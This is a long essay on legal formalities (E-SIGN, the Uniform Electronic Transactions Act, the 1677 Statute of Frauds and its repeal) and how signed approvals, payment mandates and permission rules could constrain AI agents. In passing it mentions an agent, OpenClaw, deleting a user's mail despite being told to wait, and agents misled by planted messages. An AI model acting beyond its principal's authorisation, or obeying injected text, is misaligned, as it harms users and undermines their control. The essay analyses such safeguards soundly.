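The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, usually called E-SIGN, dates from 2000. Its main rule bars courts from denying legal effect to a signature or contract solely because it is electronic. The chapter also defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to one without any individual reviewing it at the time. This definition covers both simple ordering systems and AI agents. A court may not reject a contract solely because such a program helped make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

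The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, lets two electronic agents make a contract even if no individual knew about it. Suppose a carmaker's stock system orders 500 brake discs at night and the supplier's system accepts. Both companies are bound even though nobody at either one intended that order, because the necessary intention comes from having programmed and used the machines. The drafters mostly had preset programs in mind. Their official comment treats such an agent as a tool, but it also anticipates autonomous software and leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

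According to the U.S. Code, Congress excluded wills, family law and most of the Uniform Commercial Code from E-SIGN's general rule. It also excluded notices of eviction, foreclosure, product recalls and the end of health insurance or utility services. These exceptions leave in place whatever form other laws require, but do not themselves require paper. Many of the notices concern a serious loss to someone who did not start the process and might easily miss an email.

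Two provisions attach milder consequences to a skipped step than the law of wills does. When a law entitles consumers to information in writing, E-SIGN lets a business send it electronically only if they consent in a way that reasonably shows they can open the files. But a contract does not fail solely because the business skipped that confirmation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act helps people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel the order if the seller's system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen, which the official comment suggests but the statute does not require.

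This rule offers little protection to someone who shops through an AI agent. It covers only errors made by individuals, so the general law of mistake governs errors made by the software. The agent would probably also answer the confirmation screen itself.

### Whose act was it?

E-SIGN does not specify when an agent's action is attributable to a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides only that a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may prove in any way, including by showing that a password or other security procedure worked. That is enough for the brake discs, but it is less helpful in an example from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in which a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The login proves whose agent made the booking, but not that the user agreed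 to the price.

Some scholars doubt that there is any agreement to enforce when software negotiates. Under the objective theory, contract law generally judges people by their outward words and conduct. Read literally, the theory implies that two language models make a contract when they exchange an offer and an acceptance. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, rejects the literal reading because of this result. In his view, courts rely on outward words because they are evidence of what people meant. A seller who regrets a deal may claim that he was joking, and the court has good reason not to take his word for it. This view extends the evidentiary function of form to all of contract law. If words matter only as proof of someone's intention, courts have nothing to enforce when a model's output is disconnected from anyone's intention.

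Hoffman's reply, *Agentic...Zombies?*, largely accepts the theory but objects that real disputes will not involve two models talking in isolation. Forty-nine states have enacted the provision on electronic agents, and he reads it and E-SIGN as settling that an agent's actions are attributed to the person who deployed it. He argues that the hard cases are those in which people authorised the agent but not the transaction.

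In one of Hoffman's examples, a purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the buyer to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act adopts it, including terms the principal never read. The company will say that it did not know about the clause, and the suppliers will answer that it chose not to look. Hoffman also worries that if "my agent did it" were a good defence, companies would give their agents more freedom and disclaim more of the results. A Canadian tribunal has already rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own promise of a refund.

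Hoffman's argument about incentives seems stronger than his reading of E-SIGN. The federal statute protects an agent's transaction only if the agent's action is attributable to its principal, and it leaves that question to other law, usually the law of agency. Toomey's evidentiary account also helps with Hoffman's harder cases. If the agent's words are poor evidence of what its principal wanted, a court needs better evidence. A record of the principal's authorisation, made before the transaction, could provide it, but neither American statute requires one.

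The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. Two companies could therefore create their own formality, for example by agreeing that only orders signed with a designated cryptographic key count. Posner preferred this sort of voluntary precaution to mandatory forms.

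The model law also bars the other party from relying on an automated action if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. A customer who buys a $2,000 laptop from a shop's agent for $2 probably could not hold the shop to that price. At $1,000 the case is much harder, because shops do hold half-price sales, and a judge would have to work out what each side expected.

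### Laws that require a human step

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a witness requirement. It concerns remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the software matches a man at a stadium gate to a list of banned visitors, staff may not turn him away on that basis until two such people have each checked the match.

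The two-person requirement combines a formality with judgment, since an inspector can mechanically check whether two people signed off, but each of them has to judge whether the faces match. It is meant to make staff pause and to protect people from misidentification, and the sign-offs leave some evidence. It restrains people who act on a machine's output, whereas a gate on an AI agent restrains the machine's own action. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are among the most important uses of the technology. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027. The Act relies mainly on fines by regulators and does not void an action taken without the second check.

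American policy similarly calls for human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the procedures that verify orders from commanders, or the principle that people must take positive action to execute such a decision. A president can replace the posture review but would need Congress to repeal the statute.

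The human action makes the order effective (channelling) and gives the people involved a last chance to notice an error. Verifying the order guards against impostors. But both documents set out a policy without describing a particular check, so an officer who confirms a machine's recommendation within a minute would presumably count as a human in the loop. The policy on "informing" decisions is also harder to apply than the one on executing them, because it is much easier to tell whether a person turned a key than whether a person was meaningfully involved when software sorted the radar data.

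Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on July 21, 2026. The bill was referred to the Commerce Committee and has not passed the Senate. Its main purpose is to open large platforms to competing AI agents. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them, and the platform would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user.

A U.S. Senate discussion draft from June 2026 would attach formal conditions to AI agents' access to platforms. It covers agents that a user has expressly authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the agent entered a platform. The platform would need a way to verify that each access request came on behalf of a user. The agent could pass its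 authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) presents registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, citing the personality app linked to Cambridge Analytica as an example.

Several of these steps are weaker than they look. The draft would let the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, in which providers vouch for themselves, and would give the FTC or an approved certifier 180 days to evaluate each registration. A dishonest provider might therefore have access for months before anyone evaluated its registration. The agent would also keep the real-time record of its own actions. This serves the evidentiary function poorly if the agent malfunctions or someone hijacks it, which is when the record matters most. A platform could refuse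 an unregistered agent, much as a probate court rejects an unwitnessed will. But as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, the bill does not address when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. According to the summary from Warner's office, the FTC and an interagency group would develop proposals on harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

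### Proof of authority in software

Engineers have been building the kind of form that the bill assumes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that an AI agent shows to a website or another agent. The credential is meant to let the recipient verify which AI agent it is dealing with, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has authorized it to do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people log in to one service through another or allow an app to read their calendar.

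South and colleagues describe an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste a card number into the conversation and ask the agent to stay within budget, but the limit would then depend on the agent's reliability and resistance to attack, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw to wait did. With authenticated delegation, the user instead authorises the agent at particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. When the agent tries to book a flight, the service checks who issued the credential, whether it is still valid and whether the purchase falls within its scope. If any check fails, the service refuses the booking, even if the agent says the user has changed their mind.

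The credential also helps the receiving service. In another example, a physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can. But the agent reads only text, so it makes a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat that it did not use all the information. A credential that disclosed this limitation would have let the portal request human review.

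The user performs the formal step, usually once and in advance. The credential provides proof, gives the service a recognised sign of authority and protects against impostors. It does less to make the user think, because a person who grants an agent access to a booking service in January may not remember the terms in June. South and colleagues also want to translate permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules. The service can check these rules automatically, but a person or system must first decide whether "modest business travel" means a limit of $150 or $400 a night.

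Payment mandates tie authority more closely to a particular purchase. A mandate is a signed, machine-checkable record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses mandates to let agents, shops and banks prove to each other what a customer approved. Suppose a woman asks her shopping agent for white running shoes in her size for under $120. If she is present for the purchase, it goes roughly as follows:

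1. The agent searches for shoes and asks a shop for an offer. The shop prepares a cart with the exact shoes, price and delivery terms, and signs it, which commits the shop to the offer.
2. The woman's phone shows her the cart on a screen that the agent does not control. She approves it, for example with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the cart with a key stored on the device. The signed record is the cart mandate.
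3. The agent obtains a payment token, which stands in for the card number, and sends it to the shop with the mandate.
4. The shop's payment processor asks the card network and the woman's bank to authorise the payment. A separate payment mandate tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
5. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks for another check. If it approves, the shop sends the shoes, and the money moves through the ordinary card system.

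In this version the principal performs the formal step herself for each purchase, and the mandate can serve all four functions. It records the terms, gives her a moment to reconsider, marks the cart as approved and keeps the signing key away from the agent. If the shop later charges $180, her bank can compare the charge with the cart that she and the shop signed.

The protocol also covers purchases made while the customer is away. If she wants the agent to buy the shoes as soon as the price falls below $120, even at 4 a.m., she signs an intent mandate in advance, which describes the product, the price limit and how long the permission lasts. The agent completes the purchase when it finds a match. The price and date are still easy to check, but the agent has to judge whether an off-white trail shoe counts as a white running shoe. A looser description makes her signature weaker evidence that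 she approved the particular pair that arrives.

Single-use signed approvals apply the stricter version of this idea to any kind of action. Suppose a company's agent tries to pay a supplier $12,400. The gate holds the payment and turns its exact details into a short digital fingerprint. It adds an expiry time and a number it will never reuse, then sends the request to the finance director's phone. The phone displays the payee, account and amount from the payment itself, since a summary written by the agent could be misleading. If the director approves, the phone signs the fingerprint, number and expiry time. Before releasing the money, the gate checks the signature and expiry time, recalculates the fingerprint and marks the number as used. It blocks the payment if even one digit of the account number has changed, because the fingerprints no longer match. It also blocks any second payment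 submitted with the same approval.

This links the signature to the document more tightly than ink on paper does, but it does not ensure that the signer has the right document. If the Pavlinkos had signed their wills this way, the software would have proved that Vasil had signed Hellen's will. The director's signature proves that someone approved this account number on the director's phone, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. And approving the request makes the director think only if they read it.

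Asking for a signature on every action would be impractical, so many agent systems sort actions into those they deny, those they allow and those that need a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write these rules for particular tools and commands. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad permission cannot override a specific prohibition. It makes sense to sort actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how much harm they could do. In an inbox like Yue's, the agent might archive messages freely, ask before moving more than 50 of them to the trash, and never empty the trash. The right category for a "delete" button can depend on whether the mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days or erases them at once.

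Only the ask rule is a formality in the strict sense. An allow rule imposes no formal requirement, and a deny rule resembles the law on legal capacity, since a child who is too young to make a will cannot make a valid one by finding more witnesses. Hacker and Holweg (2026) recommend bringing both ask and deny rules into law, through a "traffic light" system that staggers the authorisation of tasks by their operational risk and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. The list would be simple to enforce where an official or a bank already has to process the act, but much harder to enforce where an agent can complete the act alone.

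The forms differ in who takes the step and in what happens without it.

| Requirement | Who performs the formal step | Functions it mainly serves | What happens if the step is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation screen for electronic orders | The customer dealing with a seller's software | Cautionary | The customer may be able to undo a mistaken order |
| Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act | Two trained people, separately | Cautionary, protective, some evidentiary | Regulators may impose fines once the rule applies |
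| US nuclear policy | The president and those who execute the order | Channelling, cautionary, protective | The policy forbids the result but names no sanction |
| AI AGENT Act, as drafted | The user authorises, the provider registers and the agent keeps records | Evidentiary, channelling, protective | The platform may refuse access |
| Authenticated delegation | The user, in advance | Evidentiary, channelling, protective | The service refuses the request |
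| Payment mandate, customer present | The customer and the shop, for each purchase | All four | The shop or bank can refuse the payment |
| Payment mandate, customer absent | The customer in advance, with the agent filling in the details | Evidentiary, channelling, some protective | The shop or bank can refuse the payment |
| Single-use signed approval | The principal, on a separate device | All four, if the principal reads the request | The gate does not run the action |
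| "Ask" rule | The principal or another approver | Cautionary, channelling | The action waits |

### Interfaces and legal authority

The software forms in the table come closest to nullity because the action does not happen without the step, whereas the AI Act mostly allows for punishment afterwards. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats this as a general advantage of software. A sales representative who exceeds their authority can still sign a contract, and the employer may have to honour it and then sue the representative. An AI agent usually acts through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that another company's server will accept. If a hotel's API has no request for a refund above $500, the agent cannot make one. Desai and Riedl call such constraints "arguably stronger" than the law's discipline of human agents, so they use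 agency law as a list of harms to avoid and do not try to make software respond to penalties.

They do not think interfaces are enough on their own, so they also want developers to train agents in duties that the law imposes on human agents, such as loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and to have agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or correct mistakes. In one of their scenarios, a business owner lets software handle sales, and it sells a product for half its value. The interface would process this as an ordinary sale unless someone had set a minimum price. OpenClaw's deletions were likewise commands that a mail service is supposed to accept. An interface is good at blocking actions that its designers left out, but it does little to prevent unwanted uses of the actions they included.

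The argument is weaker still for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. Such an agent can use every button on a website that its user can, and the website's operator may not know that an agent is involved. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act is written on the assumption that agents will enter platforms through a separate "door", and that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. Formal conditions on entering through that door have no effect on these agents.

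*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to relying on technical controls. Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant that permission. Suppose a department manager may approve purchases of up to $50,000 but gives an agent a credential for $200,000. The supplier's software will accept the credential as valid, and the dispute over the manager's authority will begin only after the supplier has shipped the goods.

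Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (November 2026), would have an independent registry record each agent and tie it to one or more identified people or companies. A cryptographically linked legal document that software can evaluate would set out the agent's authority. Each time the agent tried to act, the system would check the action against this document and the legislation, regulations and court decisions then in force. The responsible person could revoke the authority, which would stop later actions. A narrower project, the Legal Context Protocol, aims to make the legal terms of agent transactions easy to find and verify, according to *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a podcast episode from the American arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR.

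The architecture's formal steps are registration and signing the legal document, which people would complete before the agent acts. These steps mainly serve the evidentiary and channelling functions, since the other side could see in advance who answers for the agent and within what limits. How much judgment they would remove depends on the document's clauses. Blycha and colleagues distinguish deterministic clauses from those that need semantic evaluation. A $50,000 limit could be deterministic, but a requirement of "reasonable" terms would bring back case-by-case judgment, though at machine speed. The proposal is untested, and its open questions include a formal threat model and empirical validation. Its acknowledged limits include dealings with participants who never join the registry.

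## Did writing and witness requirements reduce fraud?

The formal steps in that proposal have no track record yet, but writing and witness requirements have been in force for centuries and should offer better evidence on whether compulsory formalities reduce fraud. The English Statute of Frauds of 1677, officially "An Act for prevention of Frauds and Perjuryes", is the obvious place to start. Nearly every American state copied it in whole or in part.

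### What the Act required

The rule on wills of land was only one section among 24. British History Online's *Charles II, 1677* reprints the full text, and its main requirements were these:

| Transaction | Required form | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of land, except some of up to three years | Signed writing | The tenant held only "at will", so the lease gave no security |
| Will of land | Signed writing and three or four credible witnesses | Void |
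| Trust of land | Signed writing, or a will | Void |
| Five kinds of contract, including land sales, guarantees of another person's debt and agreements that would take more than a year to perform | A note signed by the person being sued, or by an authorised agent | Nobody could sue on the contract |
| Sale of goods for £10 or more | A signed note, a deposit, part payment or part delivery | The sale was not "allowed to be good" |
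| Oral will leaving more than £30 | Three witnesses on oath, and several conditions about time and place | The will was not good |

Courts eventually settled that an oral contract covered by the Act was unenforceable rather than void, as Stollery (2023) explains in *Statute of Frauds*. A buyer who paid a deposit on land under an oral contract and then backed out could therefore lose the deposit, even though the seller could not have sued for the price. A letter signed after the deal also satisfied the Act if it admitted the terms, even if it denied any liability.

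Some sections of the Act dealt with court records. A judgment for a debt used to take effect from the first day of the court's term, even if the judge signed it weeks later, so someone could buy a field in good faith and then find it bound by a judgment signed after the sale. The Act required the signing officer to record the real date, free of charge, and made the judgment binding on good-faith buyers only from that date. The effect of this change is probably the easiest to believe in, because the law itself stopped backdating from working against those buyers, without relying on anyone to behave differently.

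### Courts that could not hear the parties

In 1677 English courts had difficulty finding out whether someone had made a promise. Open Casebook's *More About Formalism* begins its account with Slade's Case, decided in 1602. Until then, a person sued for an informal debt could often escape liability by compurgation, in which he swore that he owed nothing and a set number of other people swore that they believed him. After Slade's Case, creditors could always choose a form of action that a jury decided, which helped both honest creditors and people willing to invent a debt.

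Courts did not let the parties, their spouses, or anyone else with an interest in the result testify. Stollery quotes an illustration from Lord Bowen, a Victorian judge: if a farmer drove his gig over a man in the road, the law barred only the farmer and the man from testifying. Jurors could also decide a case on facts they knew but nobody had mentioned in court, and the loser had almost no way to challenge the verdict.

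A man who wanted his neighbour's field could claim that the neighbour had promised in conversation to sell it to him, and pay an acquaintance to swear to having overheard the promise. The neighbour could not testify to deny it. Sir Matthew Hale, the chief justice of the King's Bench, complained about this sort of case in 1671, saying that two men could not talk together without some fellow "who stands in a corner" swearing to a promise. In the same passage, quoted in the New Zealand Law Commission's *Repeal of the Contracts Enforcement Act 1956* (1997), he wished for a law requiring "some ceremony, as striking hands" for every binding promise.

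Parliament chose a better form than Hale's. A bribed witness could swear to a handshake as easily as to a promise, but a signed note has to be produced. Under the Act, a claimant with a bribed witness would also have needed a forged signature to win. This made fraud by false testimony harder, but the Act did little to prevent forgery, and the same rule of evidence helped the forger. In another of Bowen's examples, a merchant had to sit in silence while his acquaintances guessed whether the signature on a bill was his.

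*Cole v Mordaunt* (1676), a dispute over a will, is often cited as a cause of the Act. The usual account comes from a note in a law report printed more than a century later. Cole, an old man who had married a young woman, made a written will three years before his death that left £3,000 to charity. After he died, his widow produced nine witnesses who said he had made an oral will on his deathbed, leaving her everything. Most of them turned out to be lying, and she had put them up to it. Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, said he hoped to see a law under which only writing could revoke a written will.

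The Act came a year later, and its rules on oral wills seem to respond to the widow's case. The three witnesses had to be present when the will was made. The testator had to ask those present to bear witness, during his last illness, and normally in his own home or somewhere he had stayed for at least ten days. After six months, the court would hear evidence of the words only if someone had written down their substance within six days. The court could approve the will only after 14 days had passed since the death and it had called in the widow or next of kin, who might want to contest it.

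*Cole v Mordaunt* probably shaped these rules, but it cannot explain the whole Act. Hale had asked for a law five years earlier, and a version of the bill seems to have reached the House of Lords by 1674. The case is also an odd argument for replacing judgment with formal requirements, because the court caught the liars. It shows that people attempted this sort of fraud on a large scale, but not that they usually succeeded.

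People who plan to lie can also learn the required form. In *Prince v. Hazleton*, an 1822 New York case, witnesses to an alleged oral will reported that the man had ended by asking them all to take notice of what he said. New York's statute required a request of this kind. The judge thought the man must have been told what the law demanded, and that the request looked so much like "contrivance" that it cast suspicion on the whole will.

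### The French model

France had already restricted the use of oral evidence a century earlier, in the Ordinance of Moulins (1566). Transactions worth more than 100 livres needed a contract made before a notary, and courts would not hear witnesses in place of the document or against it. The rule was meant to reduce the courts' work as well as to prevent lies, since part of the stated reason was that disputes over testimony multiplied and prolonged lawsuits.

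The historian Rabel, whom Stollery quotes, believed that the English drafters had the French model in mind but applied it only to selected transactions. He thought experienced lawyers had listed the kinds of case in which uncertain evidence had caused trouble. A list like this at first fits its purpose more closely than a single price threshold, but it goes out of date, and people argue about which category a deal belongs to.

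French law still requires writing above a threshold, with exceptions for commerce. The rule's long survival suggests that French lawyers find it tolerable, but does not show that fewer witnesses lied after 1566. French law also accepts a defendant's admission in court in place of the missing document. The English Act had no such rule, and this became one of the main complaints about it.

### No count of false claims

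Nobody seems to have counted perjured claims in English court records from before and after the Statute of Frauds was passed in 1677. The law reformers who reviewed the statute in the twentieth century argued from its history, reported cases and their own experience. The largest number in the debate comes from Stollery, who reports that three series of American case digests list 10,800 cases on the statute. But those cases are disputes about the statute, such as whether commissioning a painting is a sale of goods, so the figure doesn't measure how many people lied about promises.

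A historian with enough surviving records might still find evidence that the requirements reduced fraud. If the goods rule deterred invented sales, liars should have switched to inventing smaller ones, and claims for £9 should have become more common relative to claims for £11. The Act also exempted soldiers on active service and sailors at sea, who could go on making oral wills of their movable property. If disputed oral wills became rarer among civilians but not among sailors, this would be fairly good evidence that the requirements for wills worked. The comparison would be imperfect because sailors died in different circumstances and usually had less to leave.

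Comparing the years before and after the Act would be much less informative, because many other things changed. In the decades before 1677, England had been through a civil war, a dictatorship and the return of the monarchy, and perjury may have declined as the country settled. The Act may also have partly formalized what people already did. An English court suggested in 1829 that most of the contracts the Act covered had probably been put in writing anyway.

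The largest change came later, between 1844 and 1854, when Parliament changed the law of evidence to let the parties testify on oath. Judges had also gained more control over juries and could order new trials. If false claims were rarer in 1880 than in 1670, letting honest defendants deny the promise in court might explain the decline as well as the writing requirement does.

These reforms lowered the break-even test's m, the share of bad claims that judgment misses. If that share fell from 30% to 10% in the invented example, the threshold would rise from about $9,300 to about $194,000, even though the form would stop fraud as well as before. A gate that an operator adopts because today's models are easy to fool may likewise stop being justified once models are harder to fool, and the operator will not be able to tell this from the gate's own record.

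Courts also never applied the Act strictly for long. Judges read its categories narrowly and invented exceptions, above all for contracts that one side had already partly performed. Braunstein (1989) argues in *Remedy, Reason, and the Statute of Frauds* that the usual explanations for these exceptions do not account for what courts do. A count from the nineteenth century would therefore measure the effect of a loosely applied rule, which might be much smaller than the effect of a strictly applied one.

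### The charge that it helped liars

The main objection to the Act is that it let people break promises they had really made. Lord Campbell, a nineteenth-century chief justice, said it "promotes more frauds than it prevents". The judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought in most cases it simply let a man break his word because he had not written it down formally enough. In 1937 the Law Revision Committee, which advised the British government on law reform, agreed. It accepted that the writing requirement kept out perjured evidence but thought it kept out true evidence more often.

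Campbell had faced the problem as a judge in *Sievewright v. Archibald* (1851), where he felt bound to rule for a defendant who he believed had broken his contract. The defendant had learned of the objection that won him the case only a few days before the trial.

For most of the eighteenth century, a defendant who admitted the contract could not then rely on the Act. Around 1800 the courts reversed this because, according to Stollery, they feared that defendants would lie about the contract to keep the defence. Afterwards a defendant could say under oath that he had made the promise and still win for lack of a signature. The change removed a temptation to commit perjury, but once a defendant had admitted the promise, a signature was no longer needed as evidence of it.

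The New Zealand Law Commission gives a modern example. In January 1990, PDL Industries orally agreed to sell Dellaca a warehouse. The next day, a secretary at PDL read a letter of confirmation to Dellaca's representative over the telephone. Dellaca moved in, spent a substantial sum on improvements and gave up the lease on its old premises. PDL then changed its mind. The secretary had never typed the letter, so there was no signed document and PDL could resist Dellaca's claim.

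The categories also caused trouble. The drafters apparently assumed that memories fade after a year, but the one-year rule depends on the time between making a contract and performing it, not on how old the contract is when someone sues. An oral agreement to do a job 18 months from now is unenforceable even if the dispute reaches court next week. The rule doesn't cover an agreement to do a job next month, even if nobody sues for five years.

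Whether a promise to pay for someone else must be in writing can depend on a few words. The New Zealand Law Commission gives the example of a man whose wife is buying something from a shopkeeper. If he tells the shopkeeper "I will be responsible for paying you", the promise is an indemnity and binds him without writing. If he says he will make sure that his wife pays, it is a guarantee and doesn't bind him unless it is in writing. Open Casebook reprints a Vermont case, *Lawrence v. Anderson* (1936), in which a doctor treated a man badly hurt in a car accident. According to a witness, the man's daughter told the doctor to give her father the best care and said she would pay. The father died, and the doctor billed the estate and then the widow before suing the daughter. The court decided that by billing the father he had treated the debt as the father's. This made the daughter's promise a guarantee,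 which was unenforceable because she had not signed anything.

These cases show that the Act defeated some genuine promises, but not how many, or whether they outnumbered the false claims it stopped. Arthur Corbin, the American author of a famous treatise on contracts, concluded from his study of the cases that detailed formal requirements "foster dishonest repudiation without preventing fraud". But Johnston (1996), in *The Statute of Frauds and business norms*, points out that a dispute that reaches a reported decision must differ somehow from the typical one, which the parties settle. Reported cases are especially poor evidence of deterrence, because they leave out anyone who would have invented a promise but gave up because he had no signature. They may also leave out a buyer whose seller went back on an oral deal, if a lawyer told him it was not worth suing.

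### Why guarantees and land kept the rule

England repealed most of the contract rules in the *Statute of Frauds* in 1954. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Statute of Frauds* (1980) reprints the repealing Act, which removed the writing requirement for large sales of goods, year-long agreements, promises made in consideration of marriage, and executors' promises to pay an estate's debts themselves. Only guarantees remain in the contract section of the Statute's current official text. A separate Act of 1925 kept a similar rule for land contracts.

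The case for keeping the writing requirement for guarantees was partly about caution. A committee that reported in 1953 feared that inexperienced people would take on obligations they did not understand, and that unscrupulous lenders would claim to have relied on guarantees that nobody had meant to give. A person who guarantees a brother's business loan typically gets nothing in return, may be acting out of affection, and hopes never to have to pay. Having to put the guarantee in writing gives that person time to think about the size of the debt. This argument about caution is sensible, but it differs from the argument of 1677 because it would hold even if no witness ever lied.

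The argument for requiring written land contracts relied more on habit. In 1987 the Law Commission for England and Wales found the case for dropping the rule persuasive, but nobody it consulted supported the idea and some called it irresponsible. The rule became stricter instead. Since 1989, an English contract for land has had to be in a signed document containing all the agreed terms, or there is no contract. Manitoba's commission wanted to keep its rule because most people believe they are not bound to a land deal until they sign. It warned that repeal could lead to many lawsuits over remarks nobody had meant seriously.

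Karl Llewellyn, an American commercial lawyer writing in 1931, defended the Act more broadly, arguing that it suited modern business better than it had suited the England of 1677. More people could write, and large firms needed files anyway to keep their departments informed, so the requirement now burdened honest people less. This argument is about q, the share of genuine acts that a form blocks, and it seems right about companies but applies less well to the doctor at the roadside.

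### Repeal as an experiment

If the Act reduced false claims, they should have increased wherever legislators repealed it. The repeals look like natural experiments, in which an event outside a researcher's control changes the rule for some people but not others.

British Columbia dropped the writing rules for executors, marriage and year-long agreements in 1958, and by 1980 it was the only province in Manitoba's comparison without one for sales of goods. It kept the rules for land and guarantees, and extended the guarantee rule to indemnities, so that a promise to cover someone else's debt had to be in writing in either form. In 1983 Manitoba's legislature repealed the whole Statute of Frauds against its own commission's advice. New South Wales, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory abolished the writing requirement for guarantees between 1969 and 1986.

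The New Zealand Law Commission's enquiries indicated that Manitoba's repeal of its writing requirements had caused no problems, and the predicted surge in lawsuits had not occurred after about 14 years. The Commission also reported no apparent ill effect from the Australian repeals. On this basis it proposed that New Zealand drop its remaining writing requirements for land and guarantees, but the country kept both when it rewrote its property law in 2007.

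This is some evidence against the Act, since a large, sudden increase in false claims of land sales would have been hard to miss, though a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. The commission published no figures on claims before and after repeal, and a successful false claim looks like a genuine one. There also seem to be no figures for England after 1954 or British Columbia after 1958. A better test would compare Manitoba with neighbouring Saskatchewan, where courts still treated the old Act as in force. A researcher could count lawsuits over alleged oral land sales per 1,000 land sales in each province for several years before and after 1983, and record how often the judge disbelieved the claimant.

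Manitoba's court decisions after the repeal also complicate the result. In 1989 the province's Court of Appeal refused to enforce an alleged oral contract for land because the parties had obviously expected to put it in writing. The New Zealand Law Commission approved of this, since the court was now asking directly whether the parties meant to be bound. The repeal had ended the strict requirement, but a signature still carried heavy weight as evidence of intent, so Manitoba's experience doesn't show what would happen if people stopped expecting signatures.

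The repeals also came long after the reforms to the law of evidence, so at most they show that a modern court can manage without the Act. Whether a court in 1677 could have managed without it remains open. That question may be more relevant to AI agents, because an agent that reads a planted message often has only the account of the person who planted it.

### What manufacturers did

The Law Revision Committee thought that the Act did not fit the way people do business. Stephen had similarly written in 1885 that contracting parties were usually as unaware of the Act as of the pressure of the atmosphere. In 1957 the *Yale Law Journal* tested this idea with a questionnaire to manufacturers in Connecticut. *Analysis and Proposed Reforms with Regard to the Statute of Frauds* (Stollery, 2023) reports that the 87 manufacturers who replied usually did what the Act required, but because they considered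 it sound business practice, not because of the Act. The journal concluded that repeal would have little effect on how businesses behaved.

The survey contradicts the committee about what businesses do, at least in this group, but supports Stephen's view that the Act had little influence. It also casts some doubt on the argument, set out by Kennedy, that strict forms teach people to comply.

The survey's 87 replies are limited evidence. Firms that keep careful records are probably more likely to answer a law journal's questionnaire, and people are not always right about why they follow a routine. Manufacturers in one American state in the 1950s had typists, order forms and lawyers, unlike most people who guarantee a relative's loan. The survey also measured paperwork, not fraud, so it can't show whether firms that put orders in writing faced fewer invented claims.

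The 1957 survey could not establish whether manufacturers would have put contracts in writing without the Act, which was by then 280 years old. Llewellyn believed that the habit of writing contracts down came in good part from the Act itself. If so, the manufacturers were following a practice that earlier generations had adopted because of the law, and the survey would understate the Act's effect. But bookkeeping might have produced the habit anyway, in which case the Act should not be credited with it.

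Johnston suggests a more precise way to study the question, which is to test whether firms' compliance varies with their relationship. Sophisticated firms that trade with each other regularly can punish a cheat by taking their business elsewhere, so they have little need for a document that a court would accept. They should be more likely to put an agreement in writing when they expect that a dispute might end in court. A gate on an AI agent may therefore add little protection to payments between two firms that have traded for years, and more to a first payment to a stranger.

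### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury about promises and wills was a serious worry before 1677 | Hale's complaint, *Cole v Mordaunt* and the Act's own preamble | Shown, though not how common perjury was |
| Perjury or fraud fell because of the Act | No count from before and after | Asserted |
| The Act defeated some genuine promises | Cases such as *Sievewright*, in which the judge believed the losing side | Shown |
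| It defeated more genuine promises than false ones | The opinions of Campbell, the Law Revision Committee and Corbin | Asserted |
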